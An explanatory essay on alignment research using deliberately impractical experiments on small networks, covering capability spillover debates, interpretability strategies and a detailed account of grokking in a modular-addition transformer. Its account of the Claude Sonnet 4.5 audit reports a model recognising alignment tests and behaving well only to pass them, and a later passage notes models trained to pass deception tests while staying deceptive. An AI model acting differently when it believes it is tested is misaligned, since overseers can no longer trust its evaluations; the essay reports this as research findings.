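# Deliberately impractical experiments on small models as alignment research

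## What deliberately impractical experiments are

In deliberately impractical experiments, researchers study small neural networks with methods too expensive or awkward for commercial use. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and the language models behind chatbots are very large neural networks. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, sometimes worry that their work speeds up the technology they want to make safe. An experiment with no commercial use seems to avoid this problem, because it might teach researchers how networks learn and compute while offering little to anyone who wants to build a stronger model.

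A company that sells access to a language model wants one that is cheap to train and run, but a researcher may want one that is easy to understand, even if it is very inefficient. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built such models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced almost all of the internal connections to zero so that a person could trace the few that remained. The models need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary models of the same ability, and will probably never match frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time. They are impractical as products, but they make it easier to see how a language model does things like choose the right quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text.

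The idea seems to have no founding paper, and its parts come from several debates. One is over whether to pursue a full understanding of neural networks when cruder methods give useful results sooner. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the sparse-model researchers, defends methods that "cannot themselves scale to frontier models" because they may show what to look for in larger models. Another debate is about alignment research that also advances capability. The forum post *a note about differential technological development* rejects the common defence that such research does good on balance so long as it helps alignment more than it helps capability. A third debate is about where to try out ideas. The forum post *omniscaling to mnist* recommends testing alignment methods on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and keeping the methods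 that work at every scale.

### The parts of a neural network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a toy model, meaning a network small enough, on a task simple enough, for people to study it completely or nearly so. It has two inputs, two middle **layers** of three neurons each, and one output. Every neuron in a layer is connected to every neuron in the layer before, which makes 2×3 + 3×3 + 3×1 = 18 connections, and each connection has a number called its **weight**. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's **activation**. Weights stay fixed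 after training, while activations change with the input.

Language models have the same ingredients in much larger numbers. Most are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an attention part that mainly moves information between positions in the text, and a second part, built much like the XOR network, that transforms the information at each position. Both parts add their results to a running total that passes from layer to layer.

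Training begins with random weights and a **loss**, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model the loss is usually −ln *p*, averaged over the training text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. **Gradient descent** then lowers the loss in many small steps. For each weight *w*, the computer works out how the loss *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and moves *w* the other way:

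*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The factor η is the learning rate. Training can become unstable if it is too high and is very slow if it is too low. Each step uses a batch of examples, and the batch size also affects training. Both numbers are hyperparameters, which are settings people choose before training starts.

A **seed** is the number from which the computer generates its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a different network. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, but the exceptions are a good reason not to draw conclusions from a single run.

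Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Its usual unit is the **circuit**, a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour by itself. Formally, a circuit is a set of nodes and the connections between them, with at least one path from input to output. For Gao and colleagues, a node can be as small as one neuron, while other work treats a whole attention part as a single node, so circuits from different papers may not be comparable in size.

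**Ablation** is the standard test of a proposed circuit. The researcher removes part of the network, or fixes it at its average activation, and checks which behaviours fail. The circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour fails when only the circuit is ablated. A circuit can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

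**Compute** is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, so training a model with one billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

### Three ways of being impractical

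The computation that some methods require grows exponentially with the size of the network. Suppose a researcher wants to check every possible circuit instead of guessing at likely ones. Each of the XOR network's 18 connections is either in a candidate circuit or out of it, which makes 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. (Not all of them leave a path from input to output, so the number of true circuits is lower.) Each added connection doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the budget pays for only one more connection. With five neurons in each middle layer, there are 40 connections and more than a trillion combinations. For a language model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, the number of combinations has about 30 million digits. Even with networks of two to five neurons per layer, Méloux and colleagues found the full list of circuits unmanageable, so they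 left out every circuit that kept more than about 70 per cent of the network's components.

In other cases the experiment is affordable but what it produces is inefficient. OpenAI could easily pay to train its sparse language models, but using one in place of an ordinary model would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for every answer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which announced the work, therefore aims for a fully interpretable model of moderate size rather than a frontier system. This penalty is large, but it is a weaker obstacle than an exponential one. Gao and colleagues see considerable room to reduce it through better engineering, although they doubt that sparse models will ever come near the efficiency of ordinary ones.

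Other experiments are impractical because they require training thousands of models, even though each costs very little. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* covers 3,400 small networks trained on four tasks from neuroscience. Networks that did equally well at a task could differ greatly inside, which examining a single network could not have shown. Training at every setting in a grid is called an exhaustive sweep. A grid of eight learning rates and eight batch sizes takes 64 runs, or 640 with ten seeds for each setting. Of the three obstacles, the number of runs is the easiest to overcome with money. The runs do not depend on one another, so they can be done in parallel, and a bill that rules out the work for a university group may be trivial for a large AI company.

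The work also takes researchers' time in all three cases. Gao and colleagues spent about a working day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. Barez and colleagues list compute, researcher time and slower iteration as drawbacks of mechanistic work.

### The cost of finding out and the cost of using the result

An expensive experiment can still produce a commercially valuable result. Suppose that a sweep over small models costs 1 million dollars and finds a setting that cuts the cost of training a large model by 1 per cent. If training the large model would otherwise cost 1 billion dollars, the setting saves 10 million dollars on that model alone, ten times the cost of the sweep. A saving of 0.1 per cent would have been enough to break even.

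A real sweep comes close to these figures. At the Chinese company StepFun, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models from scratch to find out how the best learning rate and batch size depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. They used nearly a million hours of computing on H800 chips, which they value at over 1 million dollars. The result fits on two lines:

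η = 1.79 · *N*^(−0.713) · *D*^(0.307)

*B* = 0.58 · *D*^(0.571)

Here *N* is the number of weights (excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers), *D* is the number of training tokens, and *B* is the batch size in tokens. For a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues offer the formula to industry as "plug-and-play". Because they published it, competitors can use it without paying any of the million dollars.

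Researchers can also find hyperparameter scaling laws with less compute. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) cites the 3,700-model sweep as an example of how much compute the search can take, and presents a method that chooses the most informative small runs to do next, which gives more accurate laws for the same compute budget. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) avoids the large search by setting up networks so that many of the best hyperparameters stay the same as the model grows. Settings tuned on a model with 40 million weights and copied to one with 6.7 billion gave better results than those published for GPT-3 at that size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. All of this is openly capability research rather than an accidental result of safety work, but it shows how directly many small runs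 can lead to compute savings on a large one.

Impracticality can keep a result out of commercial use only if the result is impractical to use as well as to find. Full enumeration meets this condition because it has to be repeated for each new network. Sparse language models also meet it, as long as they remain less efficient than ordinary ones. An exhaustive sweep may not, because once someone has run it, anyone can copy the answer. Even the first two only partly prevent commercial use. For example, a researcher tracing circuits in a sparse model might notice that ordinary training wastes effort in some avoidable way. Developers could then apply the fix to ordinary models without training another sparse one.

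### Two questions for every case

A deliberately impractical experiment does what its defenders hope if its finding transfers to larger models, especially frontier systems, without helping people who are building more powerful AI. Such help is called capability spillover, or a capabilities externality.

Good evidence of transfer comes from using small models to make a prediction that could fail, then testing it on a larger model. Li and colleagues did this on a modest scale. They fitted their formula without data from their largest combination, a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, and trained 120 models of that size to find the true optimum. They report that the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.09 per cent of the best. A billion weights is far from the frontier, so this result supports the formula over the range they tested and makes it only plausible beyond that. A trend that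 holds across several model sizes is also some evidence of transfer, as is finding the same circuit in unrelated models. A resemblance noticed only afterwards is much weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another even when the explanation behind it was correct.

Researchers disagree somewhat about who must show whether a result from a small model carries over to large ones. Méloux and colleagues, whose experiments found problems with the standards researchers use to judge explanations, grant that these problems might disappear in large models, but hold that anyone who believes so must show why. This seems fair for a result of that kind. If a standard is supposed to work for neural networks in general, one tiny network on which it fails refutes that claim. The standard may still work on a given frontier system, however, and a positive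 finding, such as an algorithm that a toy model uses, should not be presumed to hold for large models.

Evidence of spillover is harder to find. The best evidence would be a record of a company using the finding to train a commercial model, with a measured saving in compute or an improvement in loss. A capability paper that builds its method on the finding is nearly as good, but a passing citation is weak evidence. It also matters whether the company would soon have found the same thing itself, in which case the safety research only sped up the discovery. A lack of public evidence does little to rule out spillover, because AI companies often keep their training methods secret. The case against spillover therefore has to rest on how much the finding would cost to use and whether it would lead an engineer to do anything differently.

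The two questions are also in tension, because a finding that holds everywhere applies to the models that companies are training now, while one that holds only in toy models is harmless but not much use. *omniscaling to mnist* repeated a language-model experiment on MNIST, took the matching result as a sign that the effect was general, and expects it to influence how AI companies train their models, "hopefully for the better".

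## The arguments over spillover and transfer

Defenders of deliberately impractical experiments have mostly left their argument implicit. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Alignment research can speed up the development of more powerful AI.
2. Developers take up a research result when it is cheap to use and makes their models better.
3. The results of impractical experiments are neither cheap nor useful to developers.
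4. So these experiments help safety more than they help capability, and shift the balance towards safety.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. The first three statements show at most that the work is harmless, which is not enough to make it useful for alignment. To shift the balance, the experiments must also produce findings that hold in the AI systems people are worried about. Researchers disagree about whether findings transfer in this way at least as much as they disagree about spillover.

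### Has safety research sped up AI?

The clearest case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an inexpensive method that works on large models and trains them to give the kind of answers people prefer. Alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, did much of the early work on RLHF, and the leading AI companies adopted it because it makes chatbots more useful. In a forum exchange with Christiano, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that an alignment team's work at OpenAI had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have, which drew Google into closer competition and brought billions of dollars into the field. Christiano replied that the excitement came from the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free and open to everyone. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting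 attention. Neither doubted that safety work had made AI products more useful.

Studies of small networks are very different from RLHF, and there is much less evidence about spillover from interpretability. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) describe three ways such research could advance capabilities. Making a network more interpretable might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case where it had. Better tools for looking inside models might help engineers find faults faster. A finding might also inspire a new design. Two capability papers had already cited Anthropic's work on induction heads (attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) as a core motivation, and the design of the Hyena architecture later drew on it too.

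Researchers disagree about how much this has mattered. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks one could make a very long list of improvements that came from interpretability. In an early example from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining a network's decisions to find a better image classifier. Lawrence Chan, commenting on *Interpretability externalities case study*, knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to the best models or survived as models grew. Both claims can be true, because Potts counts improvements to any model, while Chan counts only improvements to the best ones, which are the relevant ones for the worry about speeding up frontier AI.

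Leo Gao, the first author of the sparse-model paper, agreed with Chan in a separate forum discussion, and added that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded. He thought that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had shaped how many engineers picture neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook does, and that this had probably improved their work in ways nobody can trace. Gao had the impression that the most important intuitions came from elsewhere. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, but a diffuse influence on how people think seems the most likely kind of spillover from studies of toy models.

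The good record may also not last. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability has done little for capability only because it is not yet good enough to be much use for anything, and they expect it to become more useful for both alignment and capability as it improves. A contributor to their post who signs as Lucius thinks alignment requires researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that is about as good as GPT-2. He expects anyone who understood that much to be able to build far better models too. A few findings also account for most of the good and harm, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless. Goodfire's *Intentional design* already describes the company's plan to use interpretability to steer how models train.

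*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* distinguishes tweaks to the current way of building models, such as a better training setting, from discoveries of new ways to build them. This debate tends to run the two together. The post tentatively suggests that interpretability is too slow to help much with tweaks, because engineers can just try things, but it is less certain about new designs. If this is right, the danger from studying small networks lies in a rare general insight, and we should expect a long run of harmless results before one appears.

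### Measuring an externality

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside advised safety researchers to avoid capability externalities, and to measure them instead of relying on intuition. They meant general capabilities, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency, not skill at a specialised task like climate modelling. Their test is whether a method improves safety by more than its effect on general capability would explain.

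They illustrate this with image classifiers. One safety goal is for a classifier to notice when an image is unlike anything it has seen in training. The usual score for this, AUROC, is the probability that the system ranks a random unusual image as stranger than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. More accurate classifiers tend to score better, so a researcher can appear to make progress on safety just by improving accuracy. But if the trend continued, even perfect accuracy would bring the score to only about 88 per cent, and going further would require methods that score higher than the trend predicts.

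Let *f*(*c*) be the safety score that the trend predicts for a model with accuracy *c*. If a new method produces a model with accuracy *c* and safety score *s*, the method's own contribution to safety is

*s* − *f*(*c*)

Suppose the trend predicts a safety score of 80 for today's classifier and 83 for a more accurate one. A method that scores 84 without changing accuracy has added 4 points beyond the trend. A method that scores 83 by raising accuracy has added nothing beyond it, although a paper reporting only the safety score would show a gain of 3.

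Some goals must be divided into parts before they can be measured this way. Hendrycks and Woodside split truthfulness into accuracy, which is a capability, and calibration and honesty, which they count as safety. A calibrated model expresses the right amount of confidence, and an honest one reports what it internally represents as true.

This test works well for techniques like RLHF, where a model can be scored before and after. It is much less informative about most impractical experiments, because they produce a finding rather than a better model. Listing every circuit in a network that computes XOR leaves every other model exactly as capable as before, so the measured externality would be zero even if the list contained a hint that later halved the cost of training. Sparse language models are easier to assess because they can be compared with ordinary models, and they perform far worse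 for the same compute. Stephen Casper, in an opinion that Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thinks most techniques that make a network more interpretable also make it worse at its task.

### Secrecy, publication and "Who will cite my work?"

A researcher who fears spillover can also restrict who sees the results. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. They would share work widely if it is unlikely to advance capabilities, such as finding another circuit of a familiar kind, but would at first share a foundational insight into how networks learn with only a few trusted people. They urge caution because nobody can withdraw an idea from the internet, and because most machine learning researchers who read a paper will care more about capability than alignment. But publication also invites criticism, attracts newcomers and builds academic credibility, and they think a solution to alignment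 is less likely without many people building on one another's work.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Hobbhahn and Chan that, if he had magical powers of coordination, he would create a large interpretability community that shared everything internally, kept it from the outside world, and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. The forum writer 1a3orn, quoted in a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, objects that interpretability tools get better when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models reasonably easily.

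Impractical experiments are attractive because they seem to make secrecy unnecessary. If nobody can profitably use a result, researchers can publish it, get criticism and attract newcomers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has defended his early work on how a tiny network learns modular addition in roughly this way. Marius Hobbhahn had suggested that an insight into why such networks suddenly begin to generalise might one day help someone make training faster. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability worried him least, since it was specific to toy models and far from the frontier, and that any effect on capability would be so indirect that he did not see how to predict it. Hobbhahn agreed that the work was good on balance. Nanda also thinks that choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to publish, because a project too dangerous to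 publish was probably the wrong project.

A forum writer known as plex proposes a blunter test, in which interpretability researchers ask "Who will cite my work?" instead of whether they can imagine a good use for it. In a post comparing interpretability with the space race, plex notes that the United States spent 4.4 per cent of its federal budget on the race at its peak, and that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Interpretability researchers, plex argues, may likewise believe they are working on safety while building tools that AI companies want for other reasons.

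The question helps correct wishful thinking. Most toy-model research probably does well on it, since the people most likely to cite such research are other interpretability researchers. But the question is hard to answer in advance, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted its premise. He did not think interpretability gets much more funding because it is directly a good commercial bet.

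Habryka thought the commercial pull acted on researchers: interpretability gives young researchers skills that AI companies pay well for, so many of them may end up doing capability work. This is a problem for the defence of impractical experiments, because making the results useless does not prevent it. Someone who spends a year retraining small networks thousands of times learns how to run many training jobs at once, whatever the experiments find. The effect is probably small for any one project.

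### The price of avoiding spillover

Even if safety research does risk speeding up AI progress, avoiding that risk may not be worth much effort. Christiano guessed that if 10 per cent of AI researchers worked on safety and none worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. The same number of extra people working directly on capability might speed it up by 3 per cent. He presented these as rough figures, to be checked against the facts of each case. He reasoned that safety researchers are not trying to speed up progress, and that the field has long overrated clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models.

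Avoiding spillover also means giving up some good safety research. Christiano would value a project by its safety progress minus *X* times its acceleration of AI, where *X* is how many units of safety progress one would give up to avoid one unit of acceleration. He prefers a project with 10 units of safety progress and 1 of acceleration to one with 1 unit of safety progress and no acceleration. The first is worth 10 − *X* and the second is worth 1, so insisting on zero spillover would mean choosing the worse project unless *X* is at least 9.

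Hendrycks accepted that the ratio of safety to capability is what ultimately matters, but did not trust researchers to estimate it. They work under commercial pressure, often for companies that want more capable models, and can easily persuade themselves that a capability advance will help safety later. A simple rule to minimize externalities is harder to bend.

The choice between these views depends partly on what a researcher would otherwise do. Someone choosing between two toy-model projects that look equally informative loses nothing by avoiding spillover, so Hendrycks's rule is clearly sensible in that case. Someone who could study deception in a frontier system and chooses a toy model only because it is safer to publish loses much more. Christiano was himself sympathetic to a narrower rule, that researchers should not build bigger models sooner just to study their safety problems earlier,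 and work on small models follows that rule automatically.

### What developers will adopt

The assumption that developers adopt what is cheap and useful seems broadly right, but it also applies to safety methods. The alignment tax is the extra resources needed to make an AI system aligned, compared with building an equally capable system that is not. A method that needs 100 times as much compute has a very large alignment tax, and competing companies are unlikely to adopt it.

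Some researchers hope for a **negative alignment tax**, where the safety method makes the system more useful. They argue that companies will build more powerful AI anyway, so the safety methods that spread will be the ones that help them do it. Their main example is RLHF, which companies adopted for commercial reasons and which also made models less likely to give dangerous answers. Another is rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. They also surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers, who generally rejected the statement that alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities should not be done. This is weak evidence for their view, because "some probability" includes tiny probabilities, so even a very cautious person could reject the statement.

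Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, replied to them with a better objection. RLHF usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, and he expects that models would become more capable if companies told their raters to ignore harmlessness. In his view, training for harmlessness still reduces capability, but training for helpfulness makes up for the loss. A method that makes AI more useful may therefore still leave the safe version harder to build than the dangerous one.

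Still, advocates of a negative alignment tax have identified a weakness in the case for impractical work. If a result is too expensive for developers to use in making AI more powerful, it is normally too expensive to use in making AI safe. An impractical experiment can then improve frontier systems only indirectly, by teaching someone something that later leads to a practical method. That method might well have spillover of its own, which the impracticality of the original experiment would not limit.

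### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The dispute over whether that detour is likely to produce useful results came to a head in December 2025, when Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda had already lost hope of complete success when Wiblin interviewed him that July. The team now starts from a goal that would help with future AI, then looks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that shows whether the work is making progress. It tries the simplest method first.

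The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did this with only a partial understanding of the model. The best method, which used a single pair of contrasting prompts, outperformed sparse autoencoders. The field had put a great deal of effort into these extra networks, which split activations into more interpretable parts.

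A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. It improved the autoencoders' scores on technical measures, such as how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. The practical prediction that classifiers built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data mostly failed when the team tested it. This is a good argument for testing methods early, but it does not show that complete understanding is impossible, and the team grants that more ambitious work might succeed with time.

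The team is sceptical of toy models for a related reason. It argues that they are so artificial and so far from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It does not rule out toy-model projects, but wants them to have an especially convincing goal and proxy task. It also sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for frontier use. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress, and wants research to be useful within about ten years.

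Gao replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not OpenAI. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong. He wants knowledge that will still apply to future AI, which will probably differ a great deal from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

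Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. He argues that researchers can test whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour, and can keep making the tests stricter. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. In 2022 the best-known circuit in a language model contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be interpretable while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

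Under his plan for transfer, researchers would first produce a fully interpretable model as good as GPT-1, then use the patterns they found in it to make the methods efficient enough for GPT-2, and so on. This could work if larger models reuse the mechanisms of smaller ones, but it could also fail at any step. Google DeepMind lists obstacles that may get worse with size, such as self-repair, where other parts of a model compensate for the part that researchers ablate and so hide what it was doing.

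Both sides want empirical feedback, and neither wants the other to stop. They differ mainly over whether a better understanding of a small model counts as progress before anyone has used that understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns that researchers who compromise between these positions might take on the extra burden of interpretability methods, get worse results on practical tasks than simpler methods would give, and have to drop any line of work that does not improve the scores.

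Ambitious researchers can also appeal to the history of science. When *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) criticised the case for the field's usefulness, Richard Ngo answered that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it weakens any claim that the research is contained, because people who can't foresee the benefits of understanding a small network can't be confident that they have foreseen the spillover.

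### Are toy models too easy?

Explaining some toy models can teach researchers something, despite an older complaint that such models are too simple for that. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in the ambitious camp, published AlgZoo, a collection of uninterpreted networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. Méloux and colleagues also ran into serious problems with networks small enough to draw by hand. If the usual methods fail on networks this small, their apparent success on a large model may only mean that nobody could check the answer.

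The complaint is stronger when researchers choose a task because they already know how to solve it. Someone who studies a network trained on a tidy mathematical problem can guess what kind of algorithm to look for and can tell when the explanation is complete. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model decides whether to trust a user. Success on the mathematical problem may therefore show only that a method can confirm a good guess, not that it can produce one. Toy models seem better suited to finding faults in methods than to showing that they work, unless something about the task or the network surprises the researchers.

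### Findings that transfer without helping developers

Nanda considered his work on a toy model harmless because it was specific to toy models and far from the frontier. His team later gave almost the same reasons for doubting that such work is useful. The two judgements are consistent, and they illustrate the tension between transfer and avoiding spillover.

A simple model helps to show how serious this is. Suppose that a finding would be worth *a* units to safety if it held fully in frontier systems, and would speed up AI by *b* units. If only a fraction *t* of it carries over, and both effects shrink in proportion, then by Christiano's way of counting its value is

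*t* · (*a* − *X* · *b*)

Reducing *t* shrinks the benefit and the harm together, so it cannot turn a bad finding into a good one, and at *t* = 0 the work does neither good nor harm. A lack of transfer is therefore a poor way to contain research. A finding is good on balance if *a* is larger than *X* · *b*, which depends on what the finding is about. Real findings need not scale so neatly, and Hobbhahn and Chan may be right that *a* and *b* usually rise together. But they also think some work, such as methods for detecting what a model represents, carries less risk than insights that could change how people design or train models.

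A finding that reveals a failure is more likely to help safety without also advancing capabilities than one that reveals an efficiency. If the faults that Méloux and colleagues found in the standards for judging explanations also exist in frontier systems, an auditor about to declare a model safe on the strength of one neat explanation would need to know. An engineer trying to train the same model more cheaply would have nothing to change. If the finding were a better learning rate, the engineer could use it immediately.

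Revealing some failures carries a greater risk of spillover. Christiano pointed out that unreliability and confident false statements keep companies from using AI in many products, so a fix for either would be commercially valuable even if safety researchers found it. Failures in the evidence for safety have the least spillover, because fixing them helps people judge whether to trust a model without making the model better at its tasks. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed such a failure by showing that a set of alignment tests had stopped working. It examined a frontier system, so there was no doubt about transfer from smaller models.

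Hobbhahn and Chan warn that once developers know how a test for deception works, they may train their models against it until the models pass while remaining deceptive in ways the test does not cover. For this reason, they suggest keeping some tests in reserve. Researchers may therefore need to be careful about who learns the details of a finding, even if it gives developers no help in building more powerful AI.

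## Networks trained only on modular addition

The toy model that Neel Nanda defended as too far from the frontier to help capability research does only modular addition, written *a* + *b* mod 113. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 50 + 60 gives 110, but 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Hours on a clock follow the same rule, starting again after 12.

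In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so they could check the network's answer to every one. They trained it on a random 30 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. Within about 1,400 passes through the training questions, the network had memorised the answers, but it still did badly on unseen questions. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose quickly to almost 100 per cent.

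Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising **grokking**. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on several simple mathematical tasks. Grokking matters for alignment because large models also sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and some of those abilities may be dangerous. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who understood how a network works internally could predict such a jump.

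### How the network adds

The network turns numbers into angles. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, go *a* steps around the circle and then *b* more. Going 113 steps brings you back to the start, so the remainder comes out without any division. The network does this on several circles at once, with steps of a different length on each. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step is an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/113. The calculation on one circle goes as follows:

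1. The embedding, the table that turns each input into a list of numbers, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). These are the positions of *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. The attention part and the neurons multiply these values together and combine the products:

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

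3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights contain cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*), which give that answer a score:

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

The network then adds up each answer's scores from all the circles and outputs the answer with the highest total. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer always has the highest total.

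Step 2 is the hardest for a network, because neurons add their inputs instead of multiplying them. But the function a neuron applies to the sum can still produce a product. If it squared the sum, *x* + *y* would become *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*², which contains *xy*. The functions in most networks produce products less exactly. Attention can also multiply, since it scales the information it moves by an amount that depends on the input.

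One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. Because 113 is prime, every circle has two wrong answers 1/113 of a turn from the right one, one on each side. They score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only 0.0015 less than the right answer's score of 1. At frequency 14, these are the answers that are 8 too high or 8 too low, since 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113. At frequency 35, the same two answers are almost opposite the right one and score −0.99, so adding the scores from both frequencies rules them out.

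The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its strongest rivals, which are 16 too high or too low, score about 2.6. That margin of about 2.4 is some 1,500 times larger than with one frequency. A larger margin makes the network more confident, because it gives each answer a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If the network multiplied all its scores by ten, the strongest rival would be 98 per cent as probable as the right answer with one frequency, but less than a billionth as probable with five.

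There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores, over every question and every possible answer. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this formula, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5 per cent had been increasing the loss. The network performed much worse when any one of the five frequencies was ablated, and it improved when everything else was.

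### Seeing the jump coming

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track it through training with two new measurements. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the key frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training questions when it can't use those frequencies, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

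Training had three phases. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training answers, and the key frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it gradually built the general method, while its ordinary loss on both the training and the unseen questions hardly changed. From then until about 14,000 passes it lost what remained of the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen questions jumped only in this last phase, so the apparently sudden discovery followed thousands of passes of steady progress.

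Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pushed the network to switch from memorising to the general method. Memorising needs more weight for every extra question, while the general method needs no more however many questions there are. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) builds on this idea, proposing that a network can contain both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and that training eventually favours the more efficient one. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without weight decay or another penalty on complexity never grokked.

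The measurements are limited as an early warning system because they depend on knowing the finished algorithm, which took a lot of work to find and applies to only one task. Even with that knowledge, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen. But the experiment shows that an abrupt change in behaviour can follow gradual changes inside a network, which gives researchers a reason to look for similar gradual changes in larger models.

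### Different seeds and different groups

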